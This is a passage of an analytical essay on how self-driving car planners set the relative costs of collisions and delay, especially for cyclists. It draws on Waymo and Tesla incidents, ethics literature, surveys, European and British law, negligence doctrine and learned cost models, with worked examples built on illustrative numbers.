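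Injury figures leave out encounters that end without contact. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that described close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Such accounts do not show how often close calls happen, but they can reveal failures to yield that crash data miss because the other person got out of the way.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

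Waymo's cars had a reputation for giving way to everyone, but in 2025 people began to notice a change. In June, SFist (2025) summarised a San Francisco Chronicle report that the cars were starting to roll forward at crosswalks before pedestrians had finished crossing. The same month, The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) described them creeping into intersections and nudging into left turns against oncoming traffic.

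Waymo confirmed that the change was deliberate. Ludwick, one of its senior product directors, said the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that Waymo needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. A pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo had accelerated as soon as he was past the front of it.

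Waymo's injury data show no sign that the new driving style has put cyclists in more danger, but the numbers are small. Over its first 170 million miles or so, Waymo reported 39 fewer cyclist injury crashes than expected, an 85% reduction, which implies about seven crashes. By June 2026 the total was nine, so there were two in the next 101 million miles, compared with about four at the earlier rate. With so few crashes, the low count could be due to chance, and the underlying rate could still have risen by up to about 70%. The first 170 million miles also include months of the new driving style, so this is not a clean comparison of before and after.

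Tesla lets drivers choose how assertively its Full Self-Driving system behaves, although they must still supervise it. The profiles range from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", and the car drives faster and changes lanes more often in the more aggressive ones. A profile might work like the adjustable reward weights in GIGAFLOW, or it might only change the target speed. Drivers cannot tell from a profile's name whether the car will accept a higher chance of hitting a cyclist.

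### When cars went instead of waiting

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In 2025, Waymos in Texas and Georgia repeatedly stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too soon. In recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the company explained that it had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A car waiting for a school bus could therefore classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to stop "impeding the other vehicle".

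This is unusually direct evidence of how competing aims can affect whether a robotaxi yields. Either a penalty for holding up the bus or a fixed rule about priority vehicles could have produced the behaviour. The danger also depends on children the car may not be able to see. If a planner accounts only for visible people, even a very high penalty for hitting a child will do little to make the car wait at a road that looks empty. In Austin, one Waymo stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

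Waymo changed the software in November 2025 and filed the recall in December. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

In another failure, as in the Tempe crash, the car lost information it needed. A Waymo was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly hid the officer from view, and the car was then involved in a collision. Waymo issued a recall that month to improve how its cars respond to people directing traffic, as reported in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

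Tesla also recalled 362,758 cars in 2023 because their driving system could behave unsafely at intersections (Fortune, 2023). In October 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the system had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. A separate NHTSA investigation concerns nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. A car could run a red light because it failed to detect the light, misread which lane the light applies to, or gave too little weight to obeying it.

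### Why bolder driving does not reveal the costs

Even a measured change in how readily a car goes first would not show which part of the software had changed. In the left turn, with the same invented costs and a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds in the cyclist's predicted arrival time, several changes would slightly reduce the margin the car needs to turn first:

| Change | Margin needed |
|---|---|
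| None | 1.56 s |
| Double the cost of waiting | 1.49 s |
| Halve the cost of hitting the cyclist | 1.49 s |
| Reduce the standard deviation to 0.38 s | 1.48 s |

Improving prediction by 5% shrinks the margin about as much as halving the cost of hitting the cyclist. But with better prediction the car still turns only when the collision probability is below 1 in 20,000, while with either change in costs it accepts up to 1 in 10,000. An outsider would need the car's predictions as well as its movements to distinguish these changes. A company could also produce the same smaller margin by relaxing a fixed safety limit, without changing any cost.

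## Should hitting a cyclist cost more than hitting a car?

Even if companies published their collision costs, people would disagree about what those costs should be. They often confuse two claims. One is that hitting a cyclist should cost more because the cyclist is likely to be hurt worse. The other is that an injury to a cyclist should count for more than the same injury to someone in a car.

### Worse injuries or extra weight

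A cost function can keep the two claims apart by multiplying each person's harm by a weight:

collision cost = sum over the people involved of (weight × harm)

If every weight is 1, the cost ratio depends only on the likely injuries. Under the illustrative injury curves, the cyclist's risk of serious injury in the left turn is 2.7 times each driver's. Since a crash between the cars could injure both drivers, hitting the cyclist costs about 1.35 times as much as hitting the other car. Giving the cyclist a weight of 2 would double that ratio.

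Giving everyone's injuries equal weight can still leave a cyclist with more risk than an oncoming driver. The self-driving car turns whenever the penalty for the expected injuries is smaller than the penalty for waiting, so the limit on expected injuries is the same for both road users. But when it turns in front of another car, the people in both cars share the risk, while a cyclist bears nearly all of it. The table compares the greatest risk of serious injury that the self-driving car would impose on the cyclist and on the oncoming driver in one turn.

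| Rule | Cost ratio | Cyclist's maximum risk compared with the oncoming driver's |
|---|---|---|
| Same penalty for every collision | 1 | 2.7 times |
| Equal weight for every injury | 1.35 | 2 times |
| Double weight for the cyclist's injuries | 2.7 | Equal |

An engineer who wants the fewest injuries would therefore choose a different cost from one who wants cyclists and drivers to run the same risk. The difference is slight in a single turn, though a company applies the same rule to millions of turns. With the invented costs used earlier and a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds in the cyclist's predicted arrival time, doubling the cost of hitting the cyclist raises the margin the car needs from 1.56 to 1.62 seconds. A cyclist at 20 km/h covers less than 40 centimetres in the extra time.

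### Who should bear the risk?

Road safety economists usually give injuries equal weight no matter who is hurt, as the U.S. Department of Transportation does with its single value for a statistical life. This values everyone's life equally and, if the estimates are right, leads to the least total harm. But adding up risks ignores who benefits from them, and Goodall points out that the people exposed to a risk don't all benefit equally. For example, if the car turns at once instead of waiting, its passenger saves ten seconds and the cyclist gains nothing.

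Another view gives priority to whoever faces the worst injury, so preventing one severe injury counts for more than preventing several minor ones that add up to the same harm. This usually favours the cyclist, but not always, because a fast oncoming car that hits the side of the self-driving car might injure the self-driving car's passenger more badly than the self-driving car would injure a cyclist at low speed.

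Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, argues for spreading the risks of the road as equally as possible unless there is a morally compelling reason not to. Reducing total harm is one such reason and takes priority over equality. The principle therefore avoids the levelling-down objection, because it never makes everyone less safe for the sake of equality.

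Berkey expects the two aims to conflict only rarely, because nobody knows in advance which side of a dangerous encounter they will be on, so a car that minimises total harm will tend to spread the risk evenly over time. That is plausible for two drivers, who are equally likely to be turning or coming the other way, but less plausible for someone who cycles to work every day and is always the unprotected person.

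Berkey suggests, though, that equal shares may be too little for cyclists and pedestrians. People who choose to travel by car expose others to a risk of serious injury or death, while cyclists impose much smaller risks and pedestrians almost none. Berkey finds it plausible that those who create the danger should bear more of it where possible. This is an argument for extra weight, but Berkey doesn't defend it in detail or say how much cyclists should get.

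One objection is that car makers already sell large SUVs that protect their occupants and endanger everyone else, and few people think this is wrong. Berkey replies that these sales should trouble us too. Buyers are normally entitled to care about their own safety, and most products can be made safer for the user without harming anyone, so people may not notice that a heavy car is an exception.

Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford who worked on the question with Ford, rejects weighing injuries. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he argues that the duty of care drivers owe one another under traffic law already answers the question. In his view, the car must resolve a conflict with the person who created it, without involving anyone else. If a cyclist swerves into the car's lane, the car must do everything physically possible to avoid the cyclist, and it may cross a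 double yellow line if nothing is coming. But it may not swerve into a driver who is obeying the law, even if that driver would probably be hurt less than the cyclist.

Gerdes also argues that a car can't reliably compare injuries in an instant, because nobody can predict how the other road users will react or what a particular impact will do to them. But his rule deals with conflicts that someone else has caused, and in the left turn the self-driving car would cause the conflict. It owes a duty of care to both the cyclist and the oncoming driver, but engineers can't determine from those duties whether a 1-in-10,000 chance of a collision is small enough. They would still have to choose a number.

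### The helmet and the small car

Goodall tests the goal of minimising harm by imagining a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A car that minimises harm always hits the rider with the helmet. Many people would find that unfair, because the rider is hit for having taken a precaution.

The same thing can happen in ordinary traffic, with no forced choice. Suppose a certain kind of crash kills 20% of riders without a helmet and 12% of riders with one, and the car counts only deaths. The car will then accept a probability of hitting the rider with the helmet that is 1.67 times as high. At that limit both riders have the same chance of dying, since 12% × 1.67 is 20%, so the helmet saves the car's passenger time without making the rider safer.

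Giving priority to the worst off makes this problem worse, because a rider without a helmet faces a more severe injury and so gets even more room. Helmets make no difference under Gerdes's rule. Engineers can also withhold helmet information from the planner, as Geisslinger and colleagues do with age, but this slightly raises the expected number of deaths.

The helmet case also raises a problem for the claim that hitting a cyclist should cost more because cyclists are hurt more. A car body protects the driver much as a helmet protects the rider, so if it is wrong to take more risks around someone because of a helmet, it seems wrong to do so because of a car. Berkey's argument about who brings the danger provides a possible answer, since a car, unlike a helmet, can kill other people. That answer would not justify taking more risks around a driver because her car has better airbags.

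Goodall's other case comes from a Google patent on where a car should sit in its lane. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) notes that the patent describes a car moving away from a large truck on one side even though this brings it closer to a small car on the other. The patent also mentions leaving more room for vulnerable road users.

In an example with invented numbers, a self-driving car passes between a truck and a small car. Moving closer to the small car makes serious injury less likely for the self-driving car's passenger and the truck driver, but more likely for the small car's driver. A collision with the truck seriously injures the passenger 30% of the time and the truck driver 1% of the time. A collision with the small car seriously injures the passenger 10% of the time and the small car's driver 15% of the time. In the middle of the lane, the self-driving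 car hits each vehicle once per 10 million passes. Closer to the small car, it hits the truck 0.5 times and the small car 1.3 times per 10 million passes.

| Serious injuries per 10 million passes | Middle of the lane | Closer to the small car |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car's passenger | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Truck driver | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Small car's driver | 0.15 | 0.195 |
| Total | 0.56 | 0.48 |

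Moving over reduces total injuries by 14% but raises the risk to the small car's driver by 30%. Weighting all injuries equally favours the move. Giving priority to the worst off does too, because the passenger in the self-driving car has the highest risk. The move also makes the three risks more equal. Gerdes's rule doesn't forbid it, as long as the car keeps a lawful distance on both sides. With these numbers, only a rule against making any group worse off would keep the car in the middle.

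Goodall himself objects that the car shifts risk from one group to another without anyone's consent. He also warns of unintentional discrimination. If small, cheap cars mostly belong to people with low incomes, a policy that leaves more room for heavy vehicles could gradually move crashes towards poorer drivers. He suggests that the public might accept such behaviour if companies explained how the software divides the risk and why.

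### Fewer deaths overall, more in one group

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, make a similar objection to judging self-driving cars by total deaths. They imagine cars that halve road deaths but kill only children getting on or off school buses. They also quote a less extreme example from Goodall, in which self-driving cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The public might still refuse these cars, even though they save 900 lives on balance.

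Their reason is partly moral and partly a prediction about how people will react. A pattern in the deaths suggests a fault that the company could have fixed. People are unlikely to excuse it, even though the same software prevents deaths elsewhere, especially if the victims were already vulnerable.

Supporters of early deployment reply that keeping self-driving cars off the road also leads to deaths. Kalra and Groves argued in 2017 for deploying the cars once they are even slightly safer than human drivers, because waiting for near-perfect ones would let preventable deaths continue. In Goodall's example, keeping the cars off the road would protect 100 pedestrians and leave 1,000 car occupants to die. This reply is strong if those are the only two options, but weaker if a software change would save the pedestrians too. Koopman and Widen are most concerned about losses that a company could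 prevent at reasonable cost.

In the lane example, whether the car may move over also depends on the baseline. Moving over puts the small car's driver at more risk than staying in the middle. But if human drivers hit small cars three times as often as the self-driving car does from the middle of its lane, the small car's driver is still much safer than around human drivers. A rule that no group may be worse off than under human drivers therefore allows the move, while the same rule with the next-best software as the baseline forbids it.

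Either rule is hard to check for deaths because they are so rare. In Britain, 45 cyclists died in crashes involving a car in 2025, or one for every 5.8 billion miles that cars travelled. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 17 billion miles without killing a cyclist. Waymo had covered 271 million miles by June 2026. Injuries are common enough to compare sooner. Waymo's data show large reductions for cyclists, pedestrians and motorcyclists, so there is no sign so far that its cars have shifted injuries onto any of these groups.

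Koopman and Widen also propose a limit on what a car may do when a crash looks likely. The car may brake or steer to reduce the harm, but it may not endanger anyone who was safe on its current path. It could not swerve away from a tree and into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They concede that this rule will sometimes lead to more injuries than necessary, but defend it as simple enough to build while people still disagree about a better one. Like Gerdes's rule, it has little bearing on a routine left turn, where the car can avoid the conflict by waiting.

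### How people divide the risk in surveys

Surveys can show whether the public would give cyclists extra weight. Krügel's 2024 dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, describes three online experiments with 1,011 Americans. In the last one, an empty self-driving car on a narrow stretch of road must pass close to either a group of five road workers on one side or a single worker on the other. The chance of hitting the single worker is always 1%, while the chance of hitting the group is 1%, 0.8%, 0.5% or 0.2%, depending on the version.

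When the chance of a crash was the same for the single worker and the group of five, 90% of participants put the single worker at risk. That share fell gradually as the group's risk fell. When the group's risk is 0.2%, the expected number of deaths is the same on both sides, because five times 0.2% equals the single worker's 1%. In a matching experiment with a runaway trolley, where the group had an 80% chance of escaping, 49% still chose to endanger the single person, and the answers about the road workers were almost identical. We would expect an even split if people compared expected deaths. But some participants had already switched to endangering the group when its expected deaths were still higher, so they must also have cared about the probability of a crash.

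In Krügel and Uhl's German survey, participants used a slider with 99 steps to move a self-driving car sideways between two other road users, either a car and a cyclist or two cars carrying different numbers of people. The self-driving car's overall collision probability was lowest in the middle and rose faster the further it moved to either side. Each participant saw one of 29 situations. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports that 4,104 people took part, but only the 1,807 who correctly answered two questions about the rules could continue.

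Survey respondents had to assume that any collision would kill everyone involved. This made the cyclist no more vulnerable than a driver, so any extra room for the cyclist must have had another reason. The survey therefore tests the second claim directly.

Participants moved the self-driving car away from the vehicle with more people in it. On average, they left about nine more steps beside a car with five people than beside a car with one. They did much the same when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, even though moving away from the fuller vehicle increased their own risk. In older surveys about unavoidable crashes, people preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers no matter what.

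Participants favored cyclists over drivers only slightly, if at all. With one person in the car on the left, they gave a cyclist on the right slightly more room than they gave a driver, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.088). The gap looked larger with five people in the car on the left. The fitted lines then put the self-driving car 65 steps from them when a driver was on the right and 56 when a cyclist was. The earlier version reports statistically significant differences for cars with four and five people, but in the published analysis the two lines did not differ significantly overall.

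Krügel and Uhl (2025) found similar results in a larger study, *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, which surveyed almost 11,000 people in eight countries. Respondents in none of the countries gave cyclists extra weight beyond that for their greater vulnerability. The surveys therefore support a higher cost for hitting cyclists because of their injuries, but offer little support for raising it further.

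Krügel lists the main objections to letting such preferences settle the matter. Preferences can be prejudiced, they come without reasons, and most participants had little experience of self-driving cars. In the German survey, 78% drove at least twice a week, so the answers largely reflect the views of people who would be inside a car. Krügel and Uhl reply that imposing a risk can be justified if the people affected have agreed to it. Survey respondents have no stake in a particular encounter, so their answers may be closer to their principles than their behavior at the wheel would be.

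### Stepping out in front of a car that always stops

The freezing robot problem arises when people learn that a car always gives way. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses it as a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball explains that pedestrians usually give way even when they have priority, because they have much more to lose and the driver might be drunk or looking elsewhere.

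A pedestrian who compares costs will step out if:

value of the time saved > probability that the car fails to stop × harm of being hit

With human drivers, a pedestrian who steps out has a small chance of being hit, but it is large enough to keep most people on the kerb. If self-driving cars reduce that chance to almost zero, stepping out becomes the better choice. The car's best response is still to stop, since hitting someone is far worse than a delay, so the pedestrian always gets to go first.

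Someone who applied the official values for time and injuries would step out in front of a self-driving car to save ten seconds only if the car failed to stop less than once in 8 million times. Many people already cross in front of human drivers who are less reliable than that, so they could start stepping out in front of self-driving cars well before the cars are perfect.

Millard-Ball sees some good in the outcome. According to his university, UC Santa Cruz, he thinks the cars could encourage neighbourhoods designed around walking, although slow journeys might also put people off using the cars. He told TransportXtra, in *self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets says study*, that cyclists could feel able to ride in the middle of a lane on streets without bicycle lanes. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* is more pessimistic, predicting that cyclists will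 stop checking before they merge and delivery drivers will double-park in front of robotaxis, until many small delays add up to a serious one.

There is little field evidence for either prediction. In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid a driver inside a car seat costume and observed 67 people who met the apparently driverless car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Most dealt with it smoothly, but problems arose when the car moved into the crosswalk just as someone was about to cross. These people were meeting the car for the first time, whereas Millard-Ball's argument is about people who have learned what the car will do. The volunteers in Soni and Fox's trial did cross repeatedly, but the vehicle was too slow to be a real threat.

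Real robotaxis have also been less predictable than the model assumes, so pedestrians who have seen them fail to stop have good reason to wait. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises a Washington Post article by Fowler, who recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk in San Francisco.

Even if people exploit self-driving cars, lowering the cost of hitting a cyclist would hardly stop them. When a cyclist rides straight into the car's path, a collision is almost certain unless the car brakes. That probability is far above the yield threshold at any plausible cost ratio, so the car brakes whether the ratio is 1 or 100. The ratio matters in borderline gaps, but cyclists can't judge those to a tenth of a second. To discourage people from riding out, a company would need either a car that sometimes fails to stop or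 a deterrent outside the cost function, such as a fine.

### A discount for rule-breakers

The responsibility principle in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner counts the risk to people who break traffic rules at less than its full value. If d is the discount, the yield threshold becomes:

yield threshold = cost of waiting / ((1 − d) × collision cost)

With the invented costs, halving the collision cost for a cyclist who runs a red light would raise the threshold from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000. No cyclist would notice the difference, so it would be a poor deterrent, and the case for it has to rest on fairness. Unlike the passengers in the self-driving car and the drivers around it, a cyclist who runs a red light has chosen to create a danger.

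Gerdes accepts that fault matters in determining whom the car may involve in the conflict, but he argues that it doesn't reduce the car's duty to the person at fault. In his view, a driver who runs a red light is still entitled to the car's best effort to avoid a crash.

Koopman and Widen object that blame can hide bad driving. They describe a case based on a 2022 robotaxi crash in California. A self-driving car is turning left at night across the path of a speeding oncoming car. The oncoming car is in a turn-only lane, so the software predicts that it will slow down and turn, but it does neither. The self-driving car abandons its turn and makes an emergency stop in the other car's path, and the two collide. The company blames the speeding driver.

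A discount would make such a crash more likely, because the software would count the speeding driver's injuries at less than their full value when deciding whether to turn. Koopman and Widen think the car should have waited in case the driver went straight. They want software to expect common violations, such as speeding and crossing outside a crosswalk, and they want companies to count every crash in their safety records, whoever was at fault.

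The software would also have to identify the rule-breaker correctly within seconds. A cyclist in the middle of a junction may have run a red light, or may have entered on green and been slow to clear it. The woman who died in Tempe was crossing away from a crosswalk, so a discount for rule-breakers would have lowered the cost of hitting her. It would also lower the cost of hitting a child who runs into the road after a ball, unless the engineers made an exception for children and the software could recognise them.

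The principle can also favour the cyclist, because it holds drivers partly responsible for the mass and speed of their cars. A planner that lowers the collision cost for road users who break rules, but ignores mass and speed, applies only part of the principle.

### What the law requires

Germany's government-appointed Ethics Commission published the first detailed code for automated driving in 2017. Rule 2 allows self-driving cars only if they cause less harm than human drivers. For unavoidable crashes, Rule 9 prohibits distinctions based on personal features such as age or sex, and it prohibits offsetting one victim against another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries may still be justifiable. The rule also forbids people who help create the risk from sacrificing people who do not. Koopman and Widen see some tension between the ban on offsetting victims and the permission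 to reduce their number.

The code is advice, but parts of it became law in 2021 in section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act. An autonomous vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what could be harmed and put human life first. If every option endangers someone's life, it may not weigh lives by personal characteristics.

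Section 1e doesn't clearly prohibit a higher cost for hitting a cyclist. Unlike age or sex, cycling is what a person is doing at the time, and the cost can be based on the likely injuries. A court might rule differently if the cost were higher than those injuries justify. The rules on weighing harms apply only when the car cannot avoid all of them. A car at a junction can usually avoid harm by waiting, so the section doesn't set its threshold for yielding.

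The European Commission's 2020 expert report goes further, but it isn't binding. Its first recommendation is that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls. The fifth is that cars should behave differently around cyclists and pedestrians where necessary, so that these groups are as well protected as other road users. The sixth is that companies should handle dilemmas using openly discussed principles for distributing risk.

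How much the fifth recommendation requires depends on what "the same level of protection" means. If it means the same total harm from one turn, weighting every injury equally is enough. If it means the same personal risk, the cyclist in the left turn needs a weight of about 2. If it means the same risk per mile, cyclists in Britain have a death rate nine times that of car occupants, and a self-driving car's collision costs could remove only part of that difference.

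The EU's binding 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles repeat the German ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics. They also bar the car from putting its occupants' lives above those of people outside it. That would rule out a cost function that counted only the car's passengers, at least where lives are at stake.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set out safety principles that aim for self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. This standard excludes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is stricter than a comparison with the average driver. The Act contains no cost ratio, but the Highway Code indicates how a careful driver behaves. Since 2022, it has placed the greatest responsibility for reducing danger on those whose vehicles can do the most harm. Koopman and Widen note that the Law Commission,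 which advises the government on law reform, had also recommended avoiding transfers of risk to vulnerable groups.

UN Regulation No. 157 set the first binding international rules for automated lane keeping systems. A car using such a system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so safely without causing another. But the regulation only covers roads where cyclists and pedestrians are banned, so it does not address the left turn.

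*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) compares these laws. The UN and EU rules aim for the "absence of unreasonable risk", mostly meaning risk to life and limb. The German ordinance on approving autonomous vehicles is ambiguous, and in places seems to assume that a car can be free of risk. The review rates the British Act as the most consistent, but also as generic. A company can choose many different collision costs and still satisfy wording like this.

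### Negligence and the cost of precautions

American courts often decide after a crash whether a risk was unreasonable. One common test, the Hand formula, compares the burden of a precaution with the loss it could have prevented. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if:

burden < probability × loss

This formula is equivalent to the yield threshold, with the cost of waiting as the burden and the collision cost as the loss. Since a cyclist is likely to suffer a greater loss than a driver in the same crash, reasonable care requires the car to take precautions against a smaller chance of hitting one. The formula supports a higher collision cost for cyclists to reflect their injuries, but not extra weight beyond that.

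Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, apply the test to a self-driving car that hits a child who has followed a ball into the road. They calculate the burden as the cost of what a reasonable self-driving car would have done minus the cost of what the car did. They set the loss at 1,869,000 for a death, 162,000 for a serious injury and 7,100 if there is no accident.

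| | Quiet street | Busy highway |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of what the car did | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| Cost of stopping abruptly | 37,000 | 1,914,000 |
| Burden | 28,000 | 1,878,000 |
| Probability × loss | 1,162,965 | 868,190 |
| Should the car have stopped? | Yes | No |

Stopping on the quiet street makes the trip a little slower and less comfortable, but on the highway the vehicle behind would run into the car and might kill its passengers.

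Both results depend on assumptions that a court could dispute. The burden on the highway is about the cost of one death, as if stopping were certain to kill a passenger. If the expected cost of the rear-end crash were less than half as high, the formula would require the car to stop there too. On the street, the probabilities appear to describe what happens once the child is in the road, but when the ball appears, it is still uncertain whether a child will follow. With these numbers, the car should stop if the chance that a child will follow is above 2.4%.

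A good overall record would not excuse a negligent turn. Koopman and Widen point out that a person who has saved a thousand lives is still guilty of a later homicide, and they want software held to the same standard. Under many American laws, a driver who causes a crash by breaking a traffic rule without an excuse is automatically negligent. A planner that treats a red light as one cost among many could therefore minimise expected harm and still leave its maker liable.

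Liability can also understate harm. In many American states, injured people receive less compensation if they were partly at fault, and in some they receive none. A company that set its collision costs at the damages it expected to pay would therefore give less weight to a cyclist who had broken a rule, even though the injuries would be the same.

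## Can engineers avoid setting the costs by hand?

Engineers can't get a collision cost from moral argument or the law, so some try to do without one. They learn from human drivers, ask people which manoeuvre they prefer, impose fixed safety distances, or rank the things a car should avoid hitting. Each method still includes a judgement about cyclists in some form, such as a rating guide or an assumed limit on how fast a cyclist can accelerate.

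### Costs inferred from human driving

Imitation learning copies what drivers did. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to estimate the costs that would make their driving optimal, so that a planner can apply those costs in situations the drivers never met. A common version assumes that drivers choose a trajectory less often the more it costs:

probability of a trajectory ∝ e^(−cost)

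The training program adjusts the weights in the cost function until the recorded trajectories are as probable as possible compared with the alternatives. If drivers usually brake early and gently when they could have braked late and hard, the program raises the weight on discomfort.

The collision cost is much harder to recover, because drivers almost never choose to crash. Suppose the recordings contain 10,000 moments when a driver could crash or avoid a crash, with all other costs equal, and every driver avoided it. If the collision cost were 5, this record would be practically impossible. Its probability would be 64% at a cost of 10, 99.998% at 20, and almost exactly 100% at 20,000. Engineers can therefore rule out a cost of 5 from these recordings but cannot distinguish 20 from 20,000.

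The gaps drivers accept contain more information. If waiting costs 1 and drivers turn in front of cyclists only when the collision probability is below 1 in 100,000, they behave as if hitting a cyclist costs 100,000. But the recordings don't show the collision probability. Ten thousand turns without a crash are consistent with any average risk from zero to about 0.03%, and so with any collision cost above roughly 3,300.

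Close calls would help, but they are rare too. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for unusual and difficult scenes. Software picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of all the miles searched.

Drivers' mistakes also distort the estimate. If a driver passes a cyclist too closely because she is looking at her phone, the training program counts the pass as evidence that she doesn't mind being close to cyclists. *Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning* (Noronha and Oh, 2026) examined 60 encounters between drivers and cyclists in Michigan. The drivers spent 39% of the recorded moments in states that could have led to a collision, although none of the encounters ended in one. A policy that copied these drivers would learn to enter those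 states too.

*Improving While Deployed* (November 2026) describes a method that learns from the moments when a human takes over from the software. It treats the six seconds before each takeover as driving to avoid, and the human's driving afterwards as driving to copy. This provides examples of bad driving without any crashes. But people take over out of impatience as well as fear, and a driver who grabs the wheel because the car is waiting for a cyclist would teach it to wait less.

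### Uber's yield model

*Autonomous vehicles featuring machine-learned yield model* (Green, Liu and colleagues, 2018), a patent granted to Uber, applies machine learning directly to the decision to yield. In one example, a car is turning left across the paths of three other vehicles. The software predicts when each vehicle will occupy the part of the junction that the car has to cross, which leaves three gaps: one before the vehicles arrive, one between them, and one after the last has gone. A learned model classifies each gap as "go" or "yield", using details such as when the gap starts and ends, how far the car has to travel, and how hard it would have to accelerate. The car takes the first "go" gap, or stops if there is none.

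To train the model, engineers need many gaps labeled with the right answer. Green and colleagues suggest several sources, including recorded driving, human reviewers and simulation. In their most detailed example, the planner generates one trajectory through the gap and another that stops. It scores both with the logic it uses to choose trajectories on the road, which can account for the required acceleration and the likelihood of a collision. If going scores better than stopping and breaks no other rule, the gap gets the label "go".

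The label now depends on the hand-set collision cost. If waiting costs 1 and a gap carries a 0.02% chance of hitting a cyclist, the scoring logic labels the gap "go" with a collision cost of 2,000 and "yield" with a collision cost of 20,000. The model never receives the collision cost, but it learns to reproduce the decisions that follow from it.

Green and colleagues also suggest discarding training examples in which yielding and going score almost the same. The model would then have to extrapolate from easier cases to borderline gaps, where the cost ratio can change the decision.

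The patent's inventors argue that a learned model is easier to adapt than handwritten rules, since cars may need to behave differently around pedestrians in Pittsburgh than in New York, for example. If engineers train the model on local driving logs, it learns local habits, which replace a cost set by hand. The patent gives no test results. Uber owns it, but that does not show that the company's cars used the model.

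### Asking people which trajectory they prefer

People who can't put a number on a collision can often say which of two manoeuvres is better. Engineers collect such choices and train a reward model to give each trajectory a score, R. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, use the standard formula, named after Bradley and Terry:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

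If 73% of raters prefer waiting for the cyclist over turning in front of her, the model scores waiting 1 point higher than turning, and the difference grows to 2.2 points if 90% prefer waiting.

These points measure how consistently people choose, not how much is at stake. If 99.9% of raters prefer an uneventful drive to a light bump, and 99.9% prefer it to a fatal crash, the bump and the crash both score 6.9 points below the uneventful drive. Engineers could instead ask raters to compare risks, such as a 1% chance of hitting a cyclist and a 5% chance of hitting a car. But then the raters would be setting the cost ratio, and they have no better information about injuries than the engineers do.

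Mbrice and colleagues tested the approach on 200 invented scenarios in which braking could not prevent a crash. The program could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied ethical theory, compared pairs of trajectories. A reward model trained on their comparisons supplied 70% of the program's reward, and a handwritten safety reward supplied the rest.

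The program trained with human feedback chose the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians in only 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). Without the feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the program learned the raters' preference for self-sacrifice and inaction over minimising casualties.

A fault in the training could also explain much of the result. The trained program never swerved left, although that was the correct answer in half of the scenarios. A preference for self-sacrifice would not obviously explain why it swerved right but never left. Two raters are also too few to tell a common human preference from a personal one.

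### A rating guide as a cost function

Waymo uses trained raters on a larger scale. Xu and colleagues asked the raters to choose three possible trajectories for each difficult scene and score them out of 10. Under the guide, raters subtract 2 points for a trajectory that is unsafe, illegal or too slow to react, and 1 point for one that brakes unnecessarily or makes poor progress. They can subtract more if a trajectory has several faults.

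This is a cost function that weighs danger twice as heavily as delay, whether the danger is to a cyclist or a driver. If the car waits unnecessarily for a cyclist, the trajectory loses 1 point. If it turns instead, the trajectory is either perfect or loses 2 points for safety. A policy trained to maximize its expected rating would therefore turn unless the chance of an unsafe result was above 50%.

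Researchers can use the ratings to score other trajectories. A trajectory close to one of the three rated ones gets the same score, and trajectories further away score lower, but never below 4, even if they would run someone over. In the example, waiting scores 9, so the yield threshold cannot be lower than 1 in 6 however harshly the raters judge a collision. Raters also see what the other road users went on to do, so they may overrate a risky turn that happened to end well.

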